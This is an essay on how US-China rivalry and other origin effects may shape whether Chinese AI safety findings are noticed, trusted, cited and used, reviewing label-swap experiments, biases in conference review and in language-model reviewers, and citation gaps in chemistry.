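# How geopolitical suspicion shapes the uptake of foreign AI safety research

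## What suspicion of a country could do to a research finding

Research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) comes from many countries, and some of their governments regard each other as rivals. The clearest example is the United States and China, which each treat some research ties with the other as a security risk. That suspicion may change how people receive a finding. A researcher in London or San Francisco might overlook, doubt or decline to use a result from Shanghai because of where it comes from, or might treat it just like a result from Toronto.

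AI safety research is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. One part of it, alignment research, is about getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Typical safety work includes testing models for dangerous abilities, looking for signs of deception, finding inputs that defeat a model's safeguards, and building better safeguards. Sheehan (2024) points out in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that scientists disagree about whether powerful AI could ever threaten humanity, and that some policy specialists think the subject distracts from harms that AI already causes.

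Dismissing a sound foreign finding can do harm, and so can trusting a mistaken one. In May 2026 the Beijing organisation Concordia AI reported in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that safeguards against misuse of leading models were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Developers abroad who ignore this finding lose a free warning if it is true, while those who believe it put scarce effort into the wrong problem if it is false.

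Discounting a warning because of its country of origin can do damage if it changes whether the reader acts. Suppose that the reader would spend C to act on a warning, would lose L by ignoring a true one, and gives the warning a probability p of being true. The reader should act when p × L is greater than C. If L is ten times C, that means acting on any warning with a probability above 10 per cent. The reader would still act on a Chinese warning marked down from 60 to 30 per cent, but would ignore it if it were marked down to 5 per cent. The reverse holds for reassuring findings, where the more harmful error is to believe a false claim that a model is safe.

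### Who does the research

University groups write much of China's AI safety research. Sheehan found in 2024 that China's leading AI companies published relatively little of it, unlike American ones. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a Concordia AI report, identified 11 research groups behind a substantial portion of the technical papers. Some of the work is practical. When the AI agent OpenClaw raised security worries in 2026, Tsinghua University and the company Ant Group published a security framework for it, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Nanjing University and a government think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, disclosed a vulnerability and supplied a patch.

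The state-affiliated Shanghai AI Laboratory is among China's most prolific producers of AI safety research. In July 2025, it and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI, which they then used to assess Chinese and foreign models. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) reports that the laboratory used Inspect, the evaluation software of the British government's AI Security Institute. Foreign evaluators therefore already know the tool behind some of its results.

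Kwan Yee Ng, who works at Concordia AI, describes it in the talk *AI Policy in China* as a "Beijing based social enterprise". Ng is also listed as a contributor to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, includes Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

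Elsewhere outside the West, India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore have AI safety institutes. They are a useful comparison because the US government does not treat these countries as it treats China. If American readers discounted Indian and Chinese work equally, rivalry between states would be a poor explanation for the discount.

### What *anquan* means

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Sheehan explains that, depending on the context, a Chinese text on AI *anquan* may concern catastrophic risks, a model's cybersecurity, or "content security", meaning control of politically sensitive output. The translation newsletter ChinAI prints "Safety/Security" in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026).

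Chinese regulators use "safety" in a political sense. In July 2025, Alex Colville of the China Media Project described standards that China's internet regulator had issued that March in the name of AI safety. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it at least monthly and guard against 31 listed risks, the first of which is violating "core socialist values". One set of sample questions, marketed as a supplement to the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. When Colville asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, two named none and praised the government's efforts to preserve minority cultures.

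But Chinese officials and scientists also use *anquan* for the dangers that concern Western safety researchers. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) analyses a national framework of September 2025 that lists content control alongside weapons misuse and loss of human control. A third version of the framework followed in September 2026. The testing bodies also cover both. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that the association's members test for outputs the government considers harmful to China's image and for whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals. It adds that the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear.

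Foreign readers disagree about what "AI safety" means in China. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI safety. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, saw a "surprising consensus" with developers abroad. Colville replied that 10 of the 17 had also contributed to the regulator's standards, and that the pledge probably used "safety" in the regulator's sense. *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse*, published by the Australian outlet The Strategist, goes further and argues that the Chinese government's definition puts the regime's security above human wellbeing.

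Some sceptics suspect that Chinese scientists stage their warnings for foreigners. The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* provides good evidence against this, since most of the statements it collects are in Chinese, and many come from speeches given to exclusively Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad. This evidence does not address Colville's complaint, which is about what the regulator demands.

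A poor "safety" score may mean that a model discussed Taiwan's democracy or that it explained how to make a nerve agent. It is usually easy to find out which by reading the paper's test questions, but readers who look only at the title or the name of the ministry behind the institute will not know.

### From publication to use

Uptake means everything that happens to a finding after publication. It has six stages, and suspicion could affect each one differently.

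| Stage | What has to happen | How suspicion could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | The finding reaches someone who could use it | Fewer visits and joint projects leave fewer people to pass it on |
| Read | That person opens the paper | The reader skips it on seeing the affiliation, or takes "safety" to mean censorship |
| Believed | The reader comes to think it probably true | The reader demands more proof than from a domestic laboratory |
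| Cited | Another author names it in print | The author uses the idea but leaves out a source that might look awkward |
| Reproduced | Another group repeats the work | An employer bans Chinese models or code from its computers |
| Used | A laboratory changes a model or a test, or officials change a rule | Managers or officials avoid seeming to rely on a rival |

If a tenth of findings were lost at each of the six stages because of their origin, only about 53 per cent would get through them all (0.9⁶), although the loss at any single stage would not look like hostility. Findings do not always go through the stages in this order. Engineers can install a security patch without citing anybody, and authors cite papers they have not read. Where a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, known as open weights, a sceptic can run the model and repeat the test before deciding whether to believe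 the paper.

### Five causes that look alike

Suppose American researchers cite a Chinese safety paper less often than an equally good Canadian one. The difference is an origin discount, which is how much less people cite or trust a finding because of its country, compared with findings of equal quality from elsewhere. It could have at least five causes.

Animus is dislike of a group that leads readers to rate its work lower, regardless of the evidence of its quality. A statistical discount involves no dislike. Readers who cannot easily judge a paper rely instead on how reliable they believe work from the same place is on average. Someone who trusts Chinese institutes' evaluations less because they think the institutes cannot publish results embarrassing to the Communist Party is applying a statistical discount, whether or not that belief is correct.

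Scientists may overlook research without judging it, because they haven't heard of it. They hear of papers through former classmates, co-authors and conference talks, so an author with few contacts in America has fewer ways of reaching American readers. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2022), in *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?*, give this sort of explanation for their finding that Chinese chemistry research is cited less than comparable work. The gap was half as large for Chinese researchers with some American training. There was no similar gap for researchers with Chinese names who worked outside China, which is evidence against ethnic animus but doesn't rule out distrust of China as a state.

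Home bias is the tendency of researchers to cite their own country's work more than a stated benchmark predicts. In *Paper tiger?*, Azoulay and colleagues (2025) base their benchmark on the relative size of countries, since a large country would collect many citations from its own researchers even if nobody favoured compatriots. Home bias alone doesn't show how Americans view China, because Americans who neglect French and Chinese papers equally also show home bias.

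Legal barriers can stop even a reader who trusts the authors from engaging with their research. In March 2025 the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which bars organisations under American jurisdiction from trading with the academy or transferring technology to it. AI Frontiers notes that the listing does not forbid non-commercial contact. However, it is unclear exactly what is allowed in a technical subject like AI, so cautious people will avoid some contact that is legal.

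Animus and statistical discounts are forms of suspicion that affect a reader's judgment, while legal barriers are rules based on suspicion. Weak networks may be a delayed effect of suspicion, if visa refusals or cancelled exchanges reduced contact between researchers, or they may be due more to language and distance.

Animus and mistaken beliefs call for different remedies, but even a well-run experiment can make one look like the other. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) had one group of participants answer questions. Others, acting as employers, saw short profiles of these workers, including whether they were from India or the United States, and said what wage they would pay. The employers offered Americans less, although Indians and Americans had done equally well. The researchers had also asked the employers how well they thought each group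 had done, and their mistaken belief that Americans had done much worse explained most of the gap. Without that question, the usual reading would have been animus against Americans. When the employers then saw the true averages, they changed their offers accordingly.

The same problem arises when an experimenter shows reviewers the same abstract, sometimes with a Chinese affiliation and sometimes with a British one. A lower rating for the Chinese version shows that the label matters, but not whether the cause is dislike, an accurate belief about average quality or a mistaken one. To separate these, the experimenter must also ask reviewers what they believe or give them better information. Economists have seldom taken this precaution. In Bohren and colleagues' review of discrimination studies from 1990 to 2018, fewer than 7 per cent included mistaken beliefs in the analysis.

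### When a gap is a bias

In *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, Traag and Waltman (2022) propose defining a bias as an unjustified direct causal effect of one thing on another. This is stricter than common usage, in which people often call any difference in citations a bias. They use "disparity" more broadly, for a direct or indirect causal effect that has a bias somewhere along its path. Suppose officials unfairly refuse visas to Chinese students, who then make fewer American contacts, and American authors cite whatever their contacts show them. The visa decisions are biased and the citations show a disparity, but no author has treated a Chinese paper unfairly, so telling authors to be more open-minded would do little good.

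A gap in citations does not by itself show that readers discount Chinese papers because of their origin. Chinese groups may work on different topics, or publish more in journals that Americans do not read, and papers may differ in quality. Researchers can control for these differences, but Traag and Waltman warn that controls can also create errors. A study might look only at papers accepted by a leading AI conference, on the theory that acceptance holds quality constant. If the reviewers set a higher bar for Chinese papers, the accepted ones will be better than the rest on average and should collect more citations. Equal citation counts would then hide a discount, and the study would report that none existed. Acceptance here is a "collider", a variable that both country and quality influence, and looking only at accepted papers creates a link between those two.

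Whether an effect counts as a bias or a disparity also depends on how detailed the researcher's causal model is. An apparently direct effect of country may run through contacts or funding. In *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply the definition to countries, controlling for the distance between cities and each city's general tendency to attract citations or partners. They still caution that some of the country effects they measure may be disparities. Scholars who moved abroad soon acquired co-authors in their new country, which does not look like personal prejudice against a nationality.

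Whether an effect is justified is an ethical judgement that data cannot settle, as Traag and Waltman stress. The statistical discount is hard to judge because, if evaluations from some country really are less reliable on average, a reader who cannot check a particular one has some reason to be wary of it. That reason weakens once the authors publish their test questions and code.

### What each kind of evidence can show

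Experiments that change or hide the authors' country come closest to isolating a direct effect, because only the country label differs. But they mostly measure whether readers believe a finding. They miss any earlier effect on whether people notice a paper, because an editor sends it to the reviewers. Few of these experiments track whether laboratories use the finding.

Citation studies cover millions of real decisions. Each citation depends on noticing a paper, reading it, believing it and choosing to cite it, so when a citation is missing, it is hard to tell which step failed. The results also depend on how well the researchers measured quality. A null model, a randomised version of the data, shows what chance and size alone would produce. Patent citations are slightly more direct evidence that research was used.

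Laws and security rules show what governments forbid, but not how much researchers also avoid activities that remain legal. Political shocks can help measure that avoidance. If a government suddenly investigates scientists with ties to one country, analysts can compare the change in that group's behavior with the change in a similar group that wasn't investigated, a method called difference-in-differences. This links the difference to the investigation, provided the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends. However, many shocks first affect who works with whom, and a fall in joint papers doesn't prove that people have stopped reading each other's work.

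Researchers can trace a particular safety finding through every stage, including private replications and changes to a model that citation counts would miss. But they have no comparison, because nobody can release the same paper again in the same month from a different country, such as Switzerland.

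## Experiments that change or hide the country of the authors

An experimenter can show the same paper to two groups of readers and change only the country printed under the title. If the experimenter assigns readers at random, the two groups will have similar expertise and prejudices on average. The quality of the paper can't explain a difference in their ratings.

Another design keeps the true affiliations but hides them from some reviewers. Reviewers can see who the authors are in single-blind review but not in double-blind review. A conference can send each paper to both single-blind and double-blind reviewers and check whether visible names help papers from some countries more than others. This tests real reviewing, and nobody has to lie. However, papers from different countries may differ in quality, so the analyst has to account for that.

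### Changing the label

*The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion* (Skopec, Issa and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2017 crossover experiment in which 347 English clinicians rated the same four medical abstracts twice, four weeks apart. Between the two rounds, the researchers switched each abstract's institution from one in a poor country, such as the University of Addis Ababa, to one in a rich country, such as Harvard, or the reverse. They presented the exercise as a speed-reading survey, and only three clinicians mentioned noticing a change.

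On a scale from 0 to 100, the rich-country label raised ratings of relevance by 4.5 points and willingness to recommend the abstract to a colleague by 3.05. It raised ratings of the strength of the evidence by only 1.35 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.06 to 2.76, which just includes zero. The clinicians marked down the usefulness of the research more than its soundness. The lower ratings of usefulness may be partly justified, since a study of HIV services in Ethiopia may be less useful to an English doctor than a British study would be. AI safety researchers have less reason to mark down foreign work in this way, because a trick that defeats a model's safeguards works equally well in both countries.

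Low ratings of relevance can still cost money. In CU Anschutz's *Physicians may be biased against research from poor nations*, Matthew Harris, who led the experiment, gives the example of a hand drill from a hardware shop, which orthopaedic surgeons can use inside a sterilised bag. He estimates that this could save England's National Health Service 100 million pounds over five years.

An earlier survey of American public health professors found less evidence that country matters. For *Does a research article's country of origin affect perception of its quality* (2015), Harris, Macinko and colleagues invited more than 9,000 professors, of whom 899 completed the survey. Each read four abstracts, two with British or German affiliations and two with Malawian or Ethiopian ones, and rated from 1 to 10 the strength of the evidence and how likely they were to recommend the abstract. Two ratings for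 each of four abstracts gave eight comparisons, and one showed a significant difference. The professors were more likely to recommend a randomised drug trial when it seemed to come from a rich country (odds ratio 1.28, 95 per cent interval 1.02 to 1.62). Even for that abstract, the ratings of strength were close (6.92 and 6.76). Eight independent comparisons at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce at least one false positive about a third of the time (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34), so this is weak evidence of any effect.

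Both experiments changed the country and the institution together, and Harvard is a stronger label than "United States". Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, separated the two. They asked 4,147 scientists in astronomy, cardiology, materials science, political science, psychology and public health to rate one abstract each from their own field. Each abstract supposedly came from a prestigious American university, a less prestigious American one, or a university in another country with prestige similar to the second. The other countries were in southern and eastern Europe, Latin America, Asia, Africa and the Middle East. Comparing the two less prestigious groups isolates the effect of country.

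Neither country nor prestige made much difference. Total scores could range from 4 to 20, and the 99 per cent confidence intervals put any effect between −0.26 and 0.28 points, or about a tenth of a standard deviation at most. Within individual fields, 2 of 36 comparisons were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. In one, political scientists were less willing to put an abstract on a conference programme if it came from a prestigious university, the opposite of the expected effect. In the other, public health researchers were less interested in opening the full text when the author worked outside the United States. The estimates for these yes-or-no choices were less precise than those for the scores, so they do not rule out moderate effects on what people choose to read.

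Only about 7 per cent of the scientists replied, and those who judge papers by their origin may have been less willing to take part. Their answers had no consequences. Nielsen and colleagues point out that the survey also made people read the abstract, so it could not detect readers who would normally have skipped it.

### Hiding the label

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) tested conference reviewers whose scores did matter. The researchers split the computing conference's reviewers at random into two groups of 121 and let only one group see who the authors were. They sent each of 500 papers to two reviewers from each group, although a few papers received only three reviews. They used the blinded group's scores as a measure of quality, then looked for kinds of paper that did better with the other group than this measure predicted.

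| Kind of paper | Odds of a favourable score from reviewers who saw the names, relative to other papers of equal blinded quality |
|---|---|
| From Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook | 2.10 |
| By a famous author | 1.63 |
| From a top-50 university | 1.58 |
| From the reviewer's own country | 1.15 (not significant) |
| From the United States | 1.01 (not significant) |

The trial found an effect of prestige but apparently none of American origin. However, the 95 per cent interval for American papers runs from 0.66 to 1.55, so the trial could have missed a moderate preference for or against them. It also compared the United States with all other countries combined, which could have hidden a penalty against one of them.

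The trial also tested an earlier stage of uptake, when committee members bid for the submissions they wanted to read before reviewing began. Those who saw the authors' names bid for 22 per cent fewer papers and favoured papers from top universities and companies. They again showed no significant preference for American papers.

The estimates of prestige bias may be too high. The two blinded reviewers of a paper often disagreed (the correlation between their scores was only 0.38), so their average score was a rough measure of quality. If papers from top universities are better in ways that this measure misses, reviewers who reward the better papers will seem to be rewarding the university. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) uses simulations to examine how such measurement error can make this test find bias where there is none.

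Earlier studies of blinding disagree about foreign authors. Tomkins and colleagues report that in an experiment with 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review* in the late 1980s, foreign authors did better when referees could see who they were. Among some 13,000 conference abstracts at the American Heart Association, however, visible names raised the acceptance rate of American abstracts more than that of foreign ones, according to Nielsen and colleagues. The association did not assign abstracts to blinded or open review at random, so other changes may have contributed.

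Reviewers might also favour authors from their own country, even if reviewers share no view of which countries are best. Walker, Barros and colleagues (2015), in *Personal attributes of authors and reviewers, social bias and the outcomes*, looked for this bias in reviews from the publisher Frontiers and seven computing conferences. They found weak evidence that reviewers treated authors differently depending on the reviewer's and author's regions. Their method cannot detect a prejudice that all reviewers share. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) reports a similar analysis of experts' ratings of published papers, which found "only the most limited evidence for national affiliation bias".

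### How strong the evidence for a country effect is

In 2018, Skopec and colleagues searched for randomised trials of geographic bias, and only 3 of the 3,501 titles they retrieved qualified. They concluded that two of the three showed some form of this bias, that one robust experiment provided strong evidence of it in medicine, and that the field needed more trials.

The review's count of two positive trials out of three overstates the evidence for a country effect. Of the two, the robust one is the experiment on English clinicians. The other found an advantage for top universities at WSDM, but American origin made no measurable difference there. The third trial compared the *New England Journal of Medicine* with the *Southern Medical Journal*, which mainly tests the journals' reputations, and found no significant effect. Harris, who led the clinician experiment, also co-wrote the review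 and was one of the two people who assessed the quality of the trials. Nielsen and colleagues' much larger experiment, published a year after the review, found almost no effect.

The experiments therefore support a small effect of country in some settings but not in others. The effect of prestige is clearer, at least in computing. Small effects matter most to readers who were already undecided. In the earlier example, the reader should act on any warning with a probability above 10 per cent. Lowering that probability by two percentage points would change the decision only if the reader had started between 10 and 12 per cent.

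### Prestige at AI conferences

Decisions about AI papers follow the same pattern, and prestige matters most for borderline work. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest in machine learning, uses double-blind review and publishes its reviews, including those for rejected papers. But authors may post their papers online before review, so a reviewer can often find out who wrote a submission.

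Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, used this leak to study more than 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026. Papers from better-ranked institutions scored higher whether or not a preprint had revealed the authors, as expected if those institutions write better papers. Scores rose more steeply with institution rank when a preprint existed. From the lowest-ranked institution to the highest, this steeper slope added between 0.06 and 0.19 points on a ten-point scale, depending on which author's institution was used, and the difference was not significant when only the first author's institution was used. Authors choose whether to post a preprint, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised one.

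Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, examined the next step, in which a senior reviewer called an area chair decides on papers with mixed scores. Among 10,416 borderline submissions from 2019 to 2025, area chairs accepted papers without an author from a top-25 institution 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often than papers that had one and received the same scores. The gap was 3.4 points when a preprint identified the authors and 0.2 points when none did.

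A gap in acceptance rates between papers with equal scores might be fair if area chairs notice merits that the scores miss. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore checked what happened to the papers afterwards. If area chairs hold one group to a higher bar, that group's accepted papers should turn out better than other accepted papers, and its rejected papers better than other rejected papers. The researchers found no sign of this for less prestigious institutions or for countries outside the group that psychologists call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic).

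That result is weaker evidence against country bias than it looks. The test would not detect a statistical discount, in which area chairs use prestige as an accurate guess about quality. The measures of later success may also share the bias under investigation. One main measure is citations, and if scientists undercite good papers from some countries, as Qiu and colleagues found for Chinese chemistry, those papers will not appear better even if they had to meet a higher standard. The other is the standing of the venue that eventually published a rejected paper, which depends on more reviewers who may have the same bias. The comparison also groups rivals of the United States with friendly countries.

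### Language models as reviewers

Some AI conferences now use language models in reviewing or let reviewers use them. A researcher can give a model the same paper hundreds of times under different author names, which no human reviewer would agree to.

In *Justice in Judgment*, Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had nine models review 252 ICLR submissions under the names of eight highly ranked universities and eight lower-ranked ones. All nine models favoured the higher-ranked group, although most comparisons were ties. That group included two Chinese universities, Peking and Tsinghua, and the lower-ranked group included a third, Henan. For four of the models, the table gives the percentage of comparisons with the opposite group in which a paper scored higher under each university's name.

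| University | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | QwQ 32B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT (US) | 18.8 | 25.9 | 24.7 | 3.2 |
| Cambridge (UK) | 13.9 | 25.1 | 21.6 | 3.0 |
| Peking (China) | 14.4 | 25.7 | 19.5 | 3.4 |
| Tsinghua (China) | 12.9 | 24.0 | 22.1 | 3.2 |
| Rostock (Germany) | 9.5 | 11.5 | 11.3 | 1.2 |
| Henan (China) | 6.3 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 1.2 |

Prestige clearly mattered more than nationality, since Peking and Tsinghua scored far higher than Rostock. There may still be a small penalty for being Chinese, because in seven of the nine models the lowest-scoring of the eight strong universities was Peking or Tsinghua. But the models may rate these two as slightly less distinguished than MIT, and the authors' names also changed with the country. Separating these explanations would require comparing universities of equal reputation in different countries.

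The test included 12 papers from a category covering alignment, fairness, safety and privacy. Averaged over the models, strong universities won 6.9 percentage points more of the comparisons than weak ones. The gaps in other categories ranged from 1.4 to 9.6 points, so safety papers were not unusual. This test is closer to a label swap on AI safety research than any of the human experiments, but it measures the effect of prestige and does not give separate results for Chinese universities on those papers.

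Some reviews show a statistical discount. Gemini's review of a paper on autonomous driving listed the University of Lagos affiliation as a minor concern because of "potential resource constraints", although the model had the full paper. In a similar audit, *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that models gave lower quality scores to papers from less prestigious institutions in every field tested.

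Newer models also respond to an author's reputation. Zhao and colleagues had five recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI rate 600 submissions. Four of the five gave ratings 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when the supposed author was a senior researcher with over 100,000 citations rather than a little-known one.

AI models can differ in which countries they favour. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) asked five models to play a professor who could share a paper, a dataset or a CV with only one of two applicants. Three large commercial models favoured applicants from poorer countries, and two small open-weight models favoured those from the Global North. In a pilot without the forced choice, every model had granted every request. A laboratory that uses a model to sort foreign research would therefore need to test that model on that task.

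One experiment did name China. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) asked four models how much they agreed with 4,800 statements on social and political topics. Agreement fell when a statement was attributed to "a person from China". It fell most for the Chinese model DeepSeek, by about 6 percentage points overall and 24 on international politics.

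The lower agreement with statements attributed to Chinese people may not reflect distrust. DeepSeek gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85 per cent agreement when it was attributed to "a person" and none when it was attributed to a Chinese person, on the grounds that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. The model was judging whether the opinion fitted the speaker. A Chinese researcher's claim that a certain prompt defeats a model's safeguards involves no such mismatch, so the size of these effects is weak evidence of how models would treat Chinese safety research.

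### Testing suspicion of a rival

None of the experiments on human readers described above tested how readers judge work labelled as coming from a rival state. They compared rich countries with poor ones, famous institutions with obscure ones, and the United States with everywhere else. Readers who see "Malawi" may wonder whether the researchers had enough money and training. Those who see "Shanghai AI Laboratory" may have no such doubts, but may suspect that the state would have suppressed an embarrassing result. A famous Chinese university might also gain more from its prestige than it loses through suspicion. We therefore can't infer the size of the effect of rivalry from the small effects of national wealth.

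None of these experiments asked people to judge an AI safety paper whose country had been switched. Researchers could run one by taking several safety findings that the field has not yet seen, with the authors' permission, and presenting each under the name of a Chinese, Indian, Canadian or American university of similar reputation, or with no affiliation. Some findings should be warnings and others reassurances, since a suspicious reader may treat the two differently. If readers trusted the Chinese version less but not the Indian one, that would point to suspicion of China in particular. Adding a state laboratory and a private company from each country would show whether readers distrust the nationality or the link to a government.

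The participants should be people who could use the findings, such as safety staff at AI companies and government evaluators. Before seeing any paper, they would estimate what share of each institution's results would hold up if others repeated the work. This precaution, from Bohren and colleagues, helps avoid mistaking false beliefs for animus. Some participants, chosen at random, would also receive the code and test questions. If the discount disappeared among those who could check the work, it would probably be statistical. If it remained, animus or a fear of seeming to rely on a rival would be more likely.

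The difficulty is finding enough people. Each group needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² participants to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups at the 5 per cent significance level. That is about 175 for an effect of 0.3, but nearly 1,600 for an effect of 0.1, the largest effect of country consistent with Nielsen and colleagues' results. AI safety is a small field, so each participant would have to judge several papers under different labels, as the English clinicians did. Ratings alone would miss much of what matters, so the researchers should also record who opens the full paper, who runs the code and who asks for a replication before acting. They would have to reveal the papers' true origins immediately afterwards, because a false label might otherwise lead a participant to act on a real warning or ignore it.

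## Citation studies across the sciences

Scientists usually have to find a paper themselves before they can cite it, whereas reviewers in an experiment are given one to read. Qiu and colleagues, three economists, did the most careful study of how Americans cite Chinese research. They chose chemistry because China has long excelled at it, so if American scientists neglect Chinese papers even there, poor quality is a less likely reason than it would be in most fields.

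### How large the gap is in chemistry

The economists began with about 659,000 chemistry papers published between 2000 and 2018, each by a team from a single country outside the United States. Chinese papers received an average of 0.94 citations from all-American teams, compared with 1.92 for papers from other countries. Part of this difference arose because China's output grew late in the period, so its papers had less time to be cited, and because they appeared in different journals.

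| Papers compared | How many fewer American citations Chinese papers received |
|---|---|
| All papers, allowing for the number of authors | 48% |
| Papers from the same year | 34% |
| Papers from the same year and journal | 24% |
| Matched papers by leading chemists | 28% |

The last row comes from a different, matched design, so the rise from 24 to 28 per cent does not mean that better controls widened the gap. The matched design tries to account for differences in quality, which are large even among papers in the same journal.

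In chemistry, the head of the laboratory is normally the last author. Qiu and colleagues listed everyone who was last author of a paper in any of 31 leading journals and kept the 1 per cent with the most papers there. After they removed Americans and a few people whose careers they could not trace, 751 chemists remained, 156 of them in China.

They then looked for a match for each Chinese paper among papers by chemists working outside China and the United States. A match had to come from the same journal and year, have a similar number of authors, and have a laboratory head who finished a PhD at about the same time. It also needed a similar number of citations from outside the United States. They used these citations to measure quality because American citations were what they were trying to explain. The matched sample contained 6,905 Chinese papers and 9,287 others.

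The economists then looked for American papers that could reasonably have cited each of the 16,192 papers. They used software from PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical research, to find later American papers on closely related topics. The software compares titles, abstracts and keywords and ignores who the authors are. This produced 188,753 pairs, each matching a chemist's paper with an American paper that might have cited it.

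The American paper cited the other paper in 3.2 per cent of pairs. With the controls in place, the probability was 0.9 percentage points lower when the chemist worked in China. Out of a thousand related American papers, about 23 rather than 32 would cite the Chinese paper, which is the 28 per cent gap. The estimate is not very precise, since the rounded figures imply a 95 per cent interval of roughly 3 to 15 fewer citations per thousand, or between a tenth and nearly half of the baseline.

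The size of the gap also depends on how much weight the quality measure gives to citations from a chemist's own country. Chinese chemistry papers get 56 per cent of their citations from China, compared with the 18.5 per cent expected from China's share of the world's chemistry papers. Qiu and colleagues therefore counted each Chinese citation of a Chinese paper as about a third of a citation. The gap fell to about 19 per cent of the baseline when they ignored home citations and rose to about 34 per cent when they counted them in full. It was negative and statistically significant in every version.

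The gap was widest among papers between the 50th and 70th percentiles of citations from outside the United States. Similarly, prestige mattered most for borderline papers at the AI conferences. Chinese chemists showed no matching reluctance to cite American work. They cited American papers about 6 per cent more than others from the same journals and years, but the difference was not significant.

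American inventors also cite Chinese chemistry papers less, which suggests that the gap extends to practical use. Patents by all-American teams cited the average Chinese paper 0.083 times and the average paper from elsewhere 0.255 times. The gap was 35 per cent among the matched papers, and about 42 per cent when the economists also matched chemists on how many patents they held. In their strictest comparison it was again 35 per cent, but significant only at the 10 per cent level. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from citations in papers, because nobody has a list of the related patents that could have cited each paper but did not.

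### What could explain the gap

Personal contact had a much larger effect on citation than country did. When the laboratory head had previously published with one of the American paper's authors, the probability of a citation rose by 5 percentage points, more than five times the China gap. Chinese chemists have fewer such contacts in the United States. The gap was only about half as large for Chinese chemists with some American training, although the difference between them and other Chinese chemists was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Chemists who win places in American laboratories may also differ in other ways, such as how they write.

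Qiu and colleagues think their evidence is best explained by American scientists being less aware of Chinese research than of research from elsewhere. Some of their results fit this explanation well. The citation gap disappeared for the most specialised Chinese chemists, whom everyone in a narrow subfield would probably know. American papers with a Chinese-named author cited Chinese work about as often as other work, perhaps because these authors hear more about research in China.

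Other results fit less well. Having an American co-author on the paper itself did not reduce the gap, nor did a long record of earlier American co-authors. Chinese chemists with more publications and citations faced a larger gap than less accomplished ones, although better-known chemists should be easier to notice. Language and distance explained little of the gap. Chemists in English-speaking countries had no advantage, and chemists in Japan, which is also far away and not English-speaking, faced no significant gap.

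The economists repeated the comparison for other leading chemistry countries and found a significant shortfall only for China. Swiss papers had a citation advantage of 74 per cent and German papers one of 59 per cent. The matching probably leaves out something that attracts American citations, such as contacts or particular specialities, since American chemists' prejudice in favour of Switzerland is unlikely to explain so large an advantage. The Chinese gap may partly reflect a lack of the same thing.

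Readers might also distrust Chinese papers because of well-publicised cases of fraud. To test this, Qiu and colleagues checked whether the gap was larger in subfields where journals had retracted or corrected a paper. It was slightly larger, but not significantly so. This is weak evidence against a statistical discount, because only 4.3 per cent of the Chinese papers were in such subfields, so the test had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. The test also detects only distrust that varies between subfields, and a reader who has heard that Chinese science has a fraud problem may distrust Chinese papers in all of them.

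### Suspicion of people and suspicion of a place

The main evidence against animus comes from 40 chemists with Chinese names who worked outside mainland China: 13 in Taiwan, 8 in Hong Kong, 8 in Singapore and 11 in other countries. American scientists cited them as often as anyone else, and the difference between them and chemists in China was statistically significant. The result also held for the 29 in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore alone, so it does not depend on a select few who found jobs in Europe or Japan.

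This pattern is still compatible with distrust of China as a state. Qiu and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out hostility to Chinese institutions, because their sample includes no non-Chinese chemists working in China. If American readers neglected those chemists too, the cause would have to be something about the place, although it could be weak contacts rather than suspicion.

Of the 155 Chinese chemists with matched papers, 53 worked for the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a national network of state research institutes. If suspicion of the state explained the gap, the gap might be largest for the academy's papers. It was smaller than for papers from Chinese universities, which is slight evidence against that explanation, although the estimate was imprecise. However, China's leading universities are also state institutions, and an American chemist may see little difference between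 them and the academy.

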